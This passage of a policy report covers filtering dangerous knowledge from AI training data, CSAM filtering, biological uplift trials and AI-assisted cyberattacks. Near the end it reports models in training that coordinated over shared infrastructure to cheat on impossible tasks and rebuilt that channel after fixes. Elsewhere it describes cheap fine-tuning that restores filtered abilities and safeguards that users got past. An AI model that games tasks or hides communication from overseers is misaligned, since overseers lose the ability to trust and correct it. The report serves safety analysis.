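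Both estimates cover only computing, and assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data is public, but the right text for a language model may be harder to assemble. Some people who want to cause harm would also lack the technical skill. Filtering could therefore stop many amateurs, who are the main concern of the developers' biological thresholds, even if it hardly delays an expert.

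What the attacker gains by restoring the ability also matters. Someone who has collected hundreds of papers on a dangerous subject could simply read them, so restoring the facts to a language model may not add much. But reading a list of viral protein sequences does not enable anyone to predict what a mutation will do, which takes a model or a laboratory. Easy recovery is therefore a more serious problem for protein models than for a chatbot that lacks some facts.

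Restoring the ability may become expensive for much larger models, because the cost rose with model size in the protein study. If the cost rose only in proportion to the number of parameters, doing this for a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost $47,000 to $79,000. This is a very rough guess, since it extends the trend to a model a thousand times as large as any in the study. That price would deter some individuals, but not a criminal organisation or a state.

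### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot announced the model that month and published the weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3, which had nearly 3 trillion parameters, with much more training after pretraining.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's statement that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the amount of training increased. The company traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security-related material in mid-training, a stage that follows the main part of pretraining and uses more carefully chosen data. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

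Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these removals, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
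| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Removing the data lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. Without the removal, the extra training would have raised the score 57.2 points above Kimi K3's, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker would notice the difference, but the released model is still very good at exploiting software flaws.

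The other five-sixths of the increase, from 33.3% to 81%, came even though Moonshot had tried to remove the security material from the added training. Some of that material may have slipped through, but most of this increase probably came from the model getting better at programming and at long tasks in general. Anthropic gave the same explanation for the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. Moonshot's experiment is better evidence for it because Moonshot trained one version with the security data and one without.

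In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It also said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. One of its reasons for releasing the model was that defenders could use it to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

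By this principle, removing the data could be worthwhile despite its modest effect, because it lowered the model's score on Moonshot's test from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. But the principle sets no upper limit on what an open model may do. The baseline moves again here, since a more dangerous open model becomes acceptable each time a closed model advances the frontier. The developer also chooses both the test and the models to compare.

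In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most capable models in cybersecurity. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

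Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations in June. Five months later, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these tests. AISI had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, and it concluded that this gap had stayed roughly the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore behind the frontier, as Moonshot had promised, but no further behind than open models usually are. The gap might have been shorter without the data removal, so AISI's result does not show that the removal was pointless.

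### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* left a model doing no better than guessing, but Moonshot's filter left a model that was still very good at hacking. Part of the reason is that the first filter removed facts, while the second was meant to remove a skill.

Deleting a piece of information from the training data keeps a model from knowing it only if the model can't work it out from the remaining data. If a developer deletes every mention of the date a small town's bridge opened, the model won't know the date, because it can't work it out from anything else it has read. But if the developer deletes every page containing 37 × 48, a model that has learned to multiply from other examples will still get 1,776. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove so many other examples that the model never learned to multiply, which would make it useless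 for ordinary arithmetic.

Much of WMDP-Bio tests isolated facts. One sample question asks which mutations scientists observed in a particular bird flu experiment. Only a limited number of documents contain the answer, and they tend to use distinctive words. A developer can therefore find them with a keyword list and delete them without affecting what the model knows about most other subjects.

Exploiting a software flaw is more like multiplication, because it shares many steps with ordinary programming, which models learn from millions of harmless documents and exercises. Moonshot kept this material because its customers want a model that programs well. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a general test of programming agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. A filter strict enough to remove the hacking skill would probably have greatly lowered that score.

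*Deep Ignorance* shows the same difference between facts and general skills. The filtered models lacked the facts about biological threats, but they could still read an abstract and answer questions about it. Reading is a general skill, which the models had learned from every document in their training data.

Protein models fall somewhere in between. Filling in a viral protein takes more than memory, because the model has to recognise patterns that related proteins share. But many of these patterns occur in only one family of viruses, so removing that family from the training data removes most of the examples a model could learn them from. Filtering seems to work less well the more of the ability a model can learn from the remaining data. Image generators can combine subjects they learned from separate pictures, so they too may keep an ability after a developer removes the most direct examples.

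The distinction between facts and skills can't account for the whole difference between the two language models, because the filtering also began at different stages. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning of training. Moonshot started with Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and removed material only from the later stages. Filtering the original pretraining data as well might have had a larger effect. Testing this would require training two large programming models from scratch, one of them without any security material, which would be extremely expensive. None of these studies attempted it.

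For now, filtering seems most useful for rare, specific knowledge that few legitimate users need. A developer worried about a skill such as hacking will probably have to rely more on restricting access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Developers can't restrict access once a model's weights are public.

### Confining knowledge to parameters that a developer can delete

Even when filtering works, legitimate researchers lose the knowledge too. Some researchers are developing training methods that would let a developer keep the knowledge and remove it later. Maiwald and colleagues describe these methods as an alternative to filtering and cite three examples, including gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024.

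A gradient specifies how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's error. Ordinarily, every document can affect every parameter. With gradient routing, the developer sets aside a small group of parameters for a subject such as virology. When the model trains on a document about that subject, the software blocks adjustments to certain other parameters, so that the new knowledge collects in the group set aside. After training, the developer can delete that group.

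The developer then has two models for little more than the cost of training one. It could offer the complete model to approved virologists and release the reduced one to everyone else. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are meant for similar groups, but they share the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have all of Mythos's capabilities. With gradient routing, the public model's weights would not contain the knowledge.

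A developer of a closed model could get some of the same benefit from ordinary filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dual-use material and putting that material in a database that only trusted users can connect to the model. Their experiment with the abstracts indicates that this could work, since the filtered models used the text they were given well. That ability weakens filtering as a safeguard for open models, but here it would let trusted users benefit from the material.

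Gradient routing leaves the other difficulties in place. The developer still has to identify the dangerous documents, and if a classifier misses some, their contents may spread through the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the reduced version could fine-tune it on the missing subject, just as with a filtered model. A skill such as hacking would be hard to confine, because much of it comes from ordinary programming, and programming data has to train the parameters that the developer means to keep. The developer would still have to protect the complete model from theft, since anyone who copied its weights would have the dangerous abilities without further training.

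## Filtering images of children from image generators' training data

Offenders use image generators to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which US law defines as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. A developer can remove every such image from the training data and still have a model that can produce them. The circle and hat experiments showed that image generators can combine what they learned from separate pictures. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on legal adult pornography may therefore be able to combine those too.

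Developers usually can't test directly whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because making or possessing it is illegal in most countries, even for research. They have to infer what the model can do from tests of its other abilities, and choose the training data on that basis.

Few people doubt that the harm is serious or that offenders will try to cause it, so the value of u is less of an obstacle here than it is for biological weapons. In terms of the rule for weighing precautions, people disagree mainly about how much harm a filter prevents (r) and how great its drawbacks are (C).

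### What developers agreed to do

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) sets out principles for companies that build or host models. Thorn, a child safety non-profit, wrote them with All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, and seven companies, including Hugging Face and Stability AI. Under these principles, developers should remove abuse material from their training data and test their models as far as the law allows. Hosting companies should assess models before offering them and take down any built to produce abuse material.

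The first of these steps is necessary because abuse material can get into training data by accident. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* warns that this can happen even to well-intentioned developers and gives the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example.

The principles also ask developers to address the risk that arises when a model learns from pictures of children alongside adult sexual content. For open models, Thorn recommends making "best efforts" to keep the two out of the same training data, which a developer can do by removing either the pictures of children or the adult material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the recommendations.

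Thorn suggests assessing a model without producing anything illegal, by checking separately whether it can generate adult sexual content and whether it can generate realistic children. If it does both readily and is good at combining concepts, it may be able to produce CSAM. This is an inference, and Thorn acknowledges that researchers are still working out when models can combine what they have learned. In Qu's experiments, language models that had mastered two operations separately could not combine them without further training. But filtering out images of children unnecessarily only loses a developer some useful training data, whereas wrongly assuming that a model can't combine the concepts may give offenders a new tool.

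Thorn's *Safety by Design* (October 2025) reported that in the principles' first year, companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery. Several leading developers had also filtered abuse material from training datasets. Thorn said that this filtering "isn't enough" because models can combine concepts they learned separately, and that more companies needed a strategy to address this. It also called on developers of open-weight models to apply the same safeguards to them as to closed models. The companies supplied the figures and Thorn did not verify them, so they are better evidence of what companies did than of how much abuse the principles prevented.

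### Counting the attempts

Creţu and colleagues studied whether removing images of children from the training data would prevent image generators from producing CSAM. They could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they tested for images of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct.

They measured how many attempts a person would need to get the image. Let r be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. (This r is unrelated to the one in the rule for weighing precautions.) The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n. Q is the smallest n for which

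1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

where α is the required chance of at least one success. The researchers set α at 0.95. If r is 0.25, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of success and eleven give 95.8%, so Q is 11. If r is 0.05, Q is 59.

When r is small, Q is roughly 3 divided by r, so even a large fall in the success rate may not be much of an obstacle. If it takes 10 seconds to make and check an image, a filter that cut the success rate to 1 in 1,000 would delay a person by a little over eight hours. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example of a delay a developer might aim for. At that speed, a 20-year delay would require a success rate below about 1 in 21 million.

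### What the filter missed

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children in collections of captioned images. The best method combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a list of words to look for in captions. On about 10,000 pictures of people, it caught 93.9% of those that showed a child, but wrongly flagged 35% of those that didn't.

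The researchers used this method to filter two collections. The smaller, CC3M, had 2.3 million images, about 7% of which showed children. The filter removed 27% of the collection but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. The larger, LAION-Face, had 34 million images. The most accurate method for that collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to label it, so the researchers used the same filter as before. It removed 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000.

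Commercial image generators can learn from billions of pictures. If 7% of a collection of 2 billion showed children, a filter that caught 94% of them would miss more than 8 million. Few developers could afford to have people check billions of pictures by hand.

### What the filtered models could still draw

For each collection, the researchers trained one model on all the images and another, with the same settings, on those left after filtering. People recruited online then judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

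The filtered models succeeded less often, but still too often for filtering to stop anyone. Q was 12 for the model trained on the smaller collection, a success rate of about 22% to 24%, and 9 for the model trained on the larger one, a success rate of about 28% to 31%. When the researchers used software to improve the prompts, Q fell to 9 and 7, respectively.

Filtering also made the children in the generated images look older, about 15 on average instead of seven or eight. The filter had therefore weakened the models' ability to depict younger children. But a 15-year-old is a child under the US definition of CSAM, so an abusive image of one would still be illegal.

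The filter gave almost no protection once the researchers trained the models further on ordinary pictures of children, which anyone with the weights can do. One filtered model then needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed one more. The children in the filtered models' images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

Even a filter that misses nothing might not protect an open model. Creţu and colleagues tested this with a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model's training data could not have included it. They could not get the character from the original model by prompting. After they trained the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses. The model could already generate glasses and was able to add them to a new character. Similarly,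 in protein models, further training that took little compute restored what a filter had removed.

### What else the filter removed

Removing images of children also affects what a model learns about the other things in those images. After filtering, the model trained on LAION-Face was worse at generating playgrounds. Every image in LAION-Face includes a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playground images. The model trained on CC3M did not get worse at generating playgrounds, perhaps because more than half of the images in CC3M showed no people.

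Both filtered models generated older-looking women when prompted for a "mother". The one trained on LAION-Face also more often generated women and mothers in the style of a painting. A standard measure of image quality hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these effects.

The filter caused some of the damage by removing pictures by mistake. Creţu and colleagues tried filters that made fewer of these mistakes but missed slightly more children. These filters corrected the age of the mothers and the style of the women with LAION-Face, but created a new problem with playgrounds with CC3M. Larger collections would probably still include enough pictures of playgrounds for a model to learn from, though those pictures might not be representative.

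### Failed safeguard or useful layer

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer "limited protection" to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. On this reading, a developer who filters out images of children makes the model worse for illustrators and teachers without stopping offenders, and may mistakenly believe the problem is solved.

A developer of a closed model could reply that the filter can be combined with other safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service blocks half of all illegal attempts and closes the account each time. If an unblocked attempt succeeds half the time, each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of ending the account and a 1 in 4 chance of producing an image. The offender therefore has a 1 in 3 chance of producing an image before losing the account. If filtering halves the success rate of unblocked attempts, that chance falls to 1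 in 5. Even a small rise in Q therefore has some value when each attempt carries a risk of detection. The benefit is smaller if offenders can easily open new accounts, which Creţu and colleagues think they would do.

The researchers did not test filtering together with other safeguards, so nobody knows how large this benefit is in practice. Developers would have to weigh it against losing about a quarter of the training data, most of which is harmless pictures without children. The reply doesn't apply to open models, because their developers have no user accounts to close.

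The experiment also tested only one way of following Thorn's recommendation. A developer could instead remove adult sexual content and keep the images of children. This seems a better choice for most general-purpose image generators, because many more of their users have a legitimate need for pictures of children than for pornography. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They also note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed images that scored high for adult content, and that later researchers still got explicit images from the model. Removing adult content is therefore difficult too, but the results of filtering out children don't show how well it would work.

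Filtering out a broader subject than children can be more effective. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model, GLIDE, whose developers trained a version without pictures of people and then could not get it to draw a person. Such a filter would prevent direct misuse, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

### From glasses to illegal images

Adding glasses to a picture of a child is a much simpler change than turning it into CSAM, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might be able to do the first but not the second. Their test pictures mostly showed the faces of clothed children. Some of the children the filter missed were probably wearing glasses, so the models may have learned from a few direct examples. For both reasons, the stand-in may have been easier for the filtered models to generate than CSAM would have been.

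Other differences suggest the opposite. The researchers trained on far fewer images than commercial developers do. The larger of their two collections gave the lower Q, and they expect a model trained on billions of images to need even fewer attempts. The finding about open weights also depends less on glasses, because further training restored the ability to depict children in one experiment and added the ability to depict a Pokémon in another.

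The stand-in is therefore good evidence that a filter which misses 6% of children can leave a model able to draw them and combine them with other concepts. It is weaker evidence about how many attempts it would take to produce illegal images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list the effect of partial filtering as an open problem in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. They cite research suggesting that an image generator needs a certain number of examples before it can combine a concept with others, which would mean a filter doesn't have to be perfect. They call for more tests with harmless stand-ins and for new model designs that prevent particular combinations.

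### Harm that investigators have found

Investigators have found AI-generated child abuse images, which are direct evidence that existing models can produce them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove online abuse imagery, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes this as an increase of 26,385% in a year. The percentage is so large because the figure for 2024 was only about 13. The IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos across the two years.

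Some of this harm falls on people who have already suffered abuse. The IWF found a web page with links to models that offenders had adapted to depict 128 named victims. The factsheet also says that offenders use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children, and that such imagery could make real victims harder for the police to identify.

These counts include only what the IWF found, which depends on how hard the charity looks, so they don't measure how much material exists. AI-generated material was still a small part of its work. According to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, the IWF had reported 426 AI-related cases in 2025 by the time the government announced its testing plan that November, up from 199 in 2024. It confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2025. But one report can cover many images, and even a small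 share of the total can seriously harm the children depicted.

This evidence should satisfy people who want to see added harm before restricting a model, at least for models like those offenders already use, but it doesn't show that filtering is the right restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model also has some support. In November 2026, the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules requiring large platforms to look for previously unknown abuse images in content that users share publicly. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The rules could limit how far an image spreads, but not prevent someone from making it.

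### Permission to test

The UK is also trying to make direct testing lawful. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says the law blocks companies from testing for this ability or exposes them to significant legal risk. As a result, developers can't tell when a safeguard has failed. AISI says most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the government to authorise testers and give them a defence against prosecution. The relevant sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under them until a minister creates it through regulations, which need Parliament's approval. The regulations can set conditions for testers and penalties for breaking them. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, and has been working with the Home Office to design the safeguards.

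The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government says it is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not at AI developers whose models they misuse.

A related offence, in force since June, covers making or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. A developer whose product might fall under this offence therefore has a reason to build in safeguards before anyone misuses it.

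Authorised testing would improve the evidence about whether models can generate CSAM, although a model's failure to produce an illegal image would still be weak evidence that it can't. Testing can also harm the people who do it, since Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to such images can cause trauma.

The Act's testing provisions do not require developers to have their models tested, so a developer can avoid finding out what its model can do. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but said that testing should be mandatory.

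## Whether ability turns into harm, and whether one developer's restraint prevents it

Offenders were using image generators to make abuse material within a few years of the tools becoming widely available. Some other dangerous abilities have taken longer to lead to harm, and a few have led to no known harm. Whether a developer should act early depends partly on how likely an ability is to lead to harm. It also depends on whether acting alone achieves anything, since a competitor may publish an equally capable model a few months later.

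### GPT-2 and a fear that came early

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts on social media. It studied these risks with outside partners while it released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million, and finally the full model with 1.5 billion. The four releases took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI's reasons for releasing the larger versions included "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and what it had learned about beneficial uses.

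OpenAI kept GPT-2 from researchers for months and then found almost none of the misuse it had feared. People who want evidence before restricting a model can cite this case, though those who favour precaution can reply that the delay was short and that everyone eventually got the full model.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, but this is weak evidence for either side because OpenAI was withholding the larger versions while it looked. It would have found little misuse if GPT-2 was harmless, or if the staged release kept the most useful versions from people who would have misused them.

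The misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 came with later models. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic found groups running hundreds of social media accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and all promoted the same political view. Anthropic described nine such operations. Delaying GPT-2 could do little to prevent harm from models seven years newer, but it gave developers some practice at releasing a model in stages.

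### Whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory

Researchers have studied the step from ability to harm most carefully in biology. They give one group of people a language model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well each does on a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one. The table shows some of the main studies.

| Task | Participants | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Models |
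|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and exercises on weapons-related subjects (2024) | 30 experts | No significant uplift | Claude 3 |
| Laboratory work (2025) | 8 | No evidence of uplift | An earlier Claude model |
| Laboratory work, randomised pilot (2025) | 10 | Slightly better, but the trial was too small to be sure | One AI reasoning model |
| Biology problems on a computer (2026) | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate | Mid-2025 |
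| Laboratory work over eight weeks, randomised (2026) | 153 novices | No significant difference in completing the main tasks | Mid-2025 |

The first three rows come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The comparison also lists a test in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.7.

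*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the large gain on computer-based problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

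AISI also found a large effect on written work. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, according to CSIS. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a 54% chance of success, which is 2.7 times as likely. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* treated odds as probability when it described success as almost five times more likely.

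Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

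Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model.

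This is the best evidence that a model's knowledge did not easily turn into practical skill in 2025, but it can't rule out a sizeable effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

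Five people succeeded without AI, so inexperience was not an absolute barrier even before models became useful, at least for people with a stocked laboratory and somewhat simplified tasks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on this barrier.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis, suggests that the models' mistakes were part of the problem. One task began with a choice of materials, which required no skill with laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.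 Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The people who chose badly might have failed at the practical work anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. But the models in the trial are about 18 months old, and Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A repeat with current models might find more uplift.

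The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of the researchers (METR, 2026). Four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers deciding on a release therefore tend to use smaller and quicker studies. For example, Reflection gave novices either its new model, Beam, or the open-weight Kimi K3 and asked them to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study involved no laboratory work and that its results were not statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the internet.

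None of these results applies to everyone who might misuse a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can use a model's information better than a lone novice can, because they can pool skills and equipment. It also notes that a small relative gain can matter more for a capable group. In a hypothetical case, a model might triple a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and raise a skilled team's chance from 40% to 50%. The team's relative gain is only 25%, but its chance rises by 10 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the novice.

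### Where misuse is on record

In cybersecurity, investigators can observe misuse directly instead of inferring it from trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to keep modifying the malware until it went undetected. In another case, a criminal stole login tokens from the systems of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

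Some outside evidence supports this account. Anthropic notes that in July Microsoft had already described how the espionage group stole data from hotel guests. That helps confirm that the attacks happened, but the evidence about Claude's part in them comes from Anthropic. News articles about the report, such as CyberScoop's, mostly relay the company's findings, so they aren't separate confirmation.

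The intrusion at Hugging Face is better documented, because both OpenAI, whose models caused it, and Hugging Face have described it. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. It also cites a timeline in which OpenAI had a warning weeks earlier, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating on impossible tasks. OpenAI found out when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the models recreated their communication channel within days. If the timeline is right, OpenAI had evidence of danger before the harm occurred and did not do enough about it. That is a problem for anyone who expects developers to respond to such evidence.

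These cases show that people misuse models to cause serious damage, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage the models added. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it has no control group of similar criminals working without AI. It acknowledges that criminals were already searching the internet for stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Still, when agents do nearly all the work of robbing 40 companies in a day and a half, it is hard to believe the person using them would have managed as much alone.

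### What a company's records leave out

A threat report covers only what a company can see on its own service. Anthropic can read suspicious conversations, connect accounts that behave alike and ban the people behind them. It analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It may notice an operation before the attack begins, because attackers often use Claude to build their tools.

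But Anthropic can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, or with another company's service. It also misses people on its own service who hide their purpose well. The number of accounts it bans therefore depends on how well it catches misuse as well as on how common misuse is, so a rise in bans could come from better classifiers rather than more misuse.

The published cases are a further subset, which Anthropic chose because they were notable or new. It says they "aren't typical misuse". They help show what attackers can do, but not how often attacks happen.

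Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It credits their safeguards, and it may well be right. But some attackers may also have got past the safeguards unnoticed, or most may not have needed a stronger model. The attackers Anthropic did catch used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A developer that restricts only its best model may therefore not prevent most current misuse.

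Investigators have to learn about misuse of open-weight models from the victims or the offenders. Police who seize a hacker's computer may find a downloaded model and a record of its use, and a company that was attacked may find traces of an AI agent in its logs. This evidence is slow to collect and usually covers only attacks that somebody noticed.

### How long harm takes to follow

In cybersecurity, attackers put AI models' new abilities to harmful use within about a year. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models began to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, when in 2023 they could complete only apprentice-level ones. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it investigated was using AI this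 way.

In biology, ability has gone longer without turning into harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. More than a year later, the biological misuse in Ortutay's account of the Anthropic report consisted of attempts the company had blocked. In one, someone wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can lead to vaccines. Anthropic did not report that anyone had been harmed.

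The most obvious explanation is that a hacker can do the whole job on a computer. CSIS adds that developers train models heavily on code, partly because it is easy to check whether code works. Easy checking also helps attackers, who lose little when an attempt fails and can try again in seconds. Someone working with biological viruses needs materials and equipment, and may wait days to learn that a step has failed.

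Many people can make money from stealing data, while very few want to start an epidemic. So even if a model made both equally easy, recorded harm would probably appear first in cybersecurity.

Precaution may also partly explain the longer gap in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, so the absence of an attack could mean that the danger was small or that the safeguards worked. If mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help, as the laboratory trial found, an ability that matters for novices may have appeared only recently, or not at all, and counting from o3's test score exaggerates the gap. Anthropic says its 2025 models fell well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

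This comparison makes it harder to recommend one policy for every kind of danger. Cybersecurity provides many small incidents to learn from, but a government that waits for them may have only months before attacks become common. Biology may allow more time, but the first clear incident could be very large.

### Rebuilding a tool that its developer withholds

Withholding a model because its developer judges an ability dangerous protects people only while nobody else can produce the same ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may be able to use published papers and public data to approximate restricted-access biological tools. They might also help people restore abilities that a developer had filtered out.

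Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *ReproBAIT*, a study for AISI and the non-profit SecureBio. They asked four AI coding agents to rebuild three specialised tools. Two of these, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3, are public tools for designing proteins. The third is for designing molecules, and its owner has described it in a paper but never released it.

Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics chip, without internet access. The researchers supplied the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. They then divided the score of the agent's version by the original tool's score, so 100% means the two did equally well on the chosen measure. The table gives each agent's best result from three attempts with the full paper.

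| Agent | Unreleased molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.4% | 112.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 94.1% | Copied known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 100.2% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.1% | 82.4% | 54.7% |

An average attempt cost about $13 for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. By contrast, dozens of academics worked on an earlier project to retrain AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Two of the agents, Kimi K3 and Qwen, run on open-weight models, so an AI company could not prevent people from using them this way.

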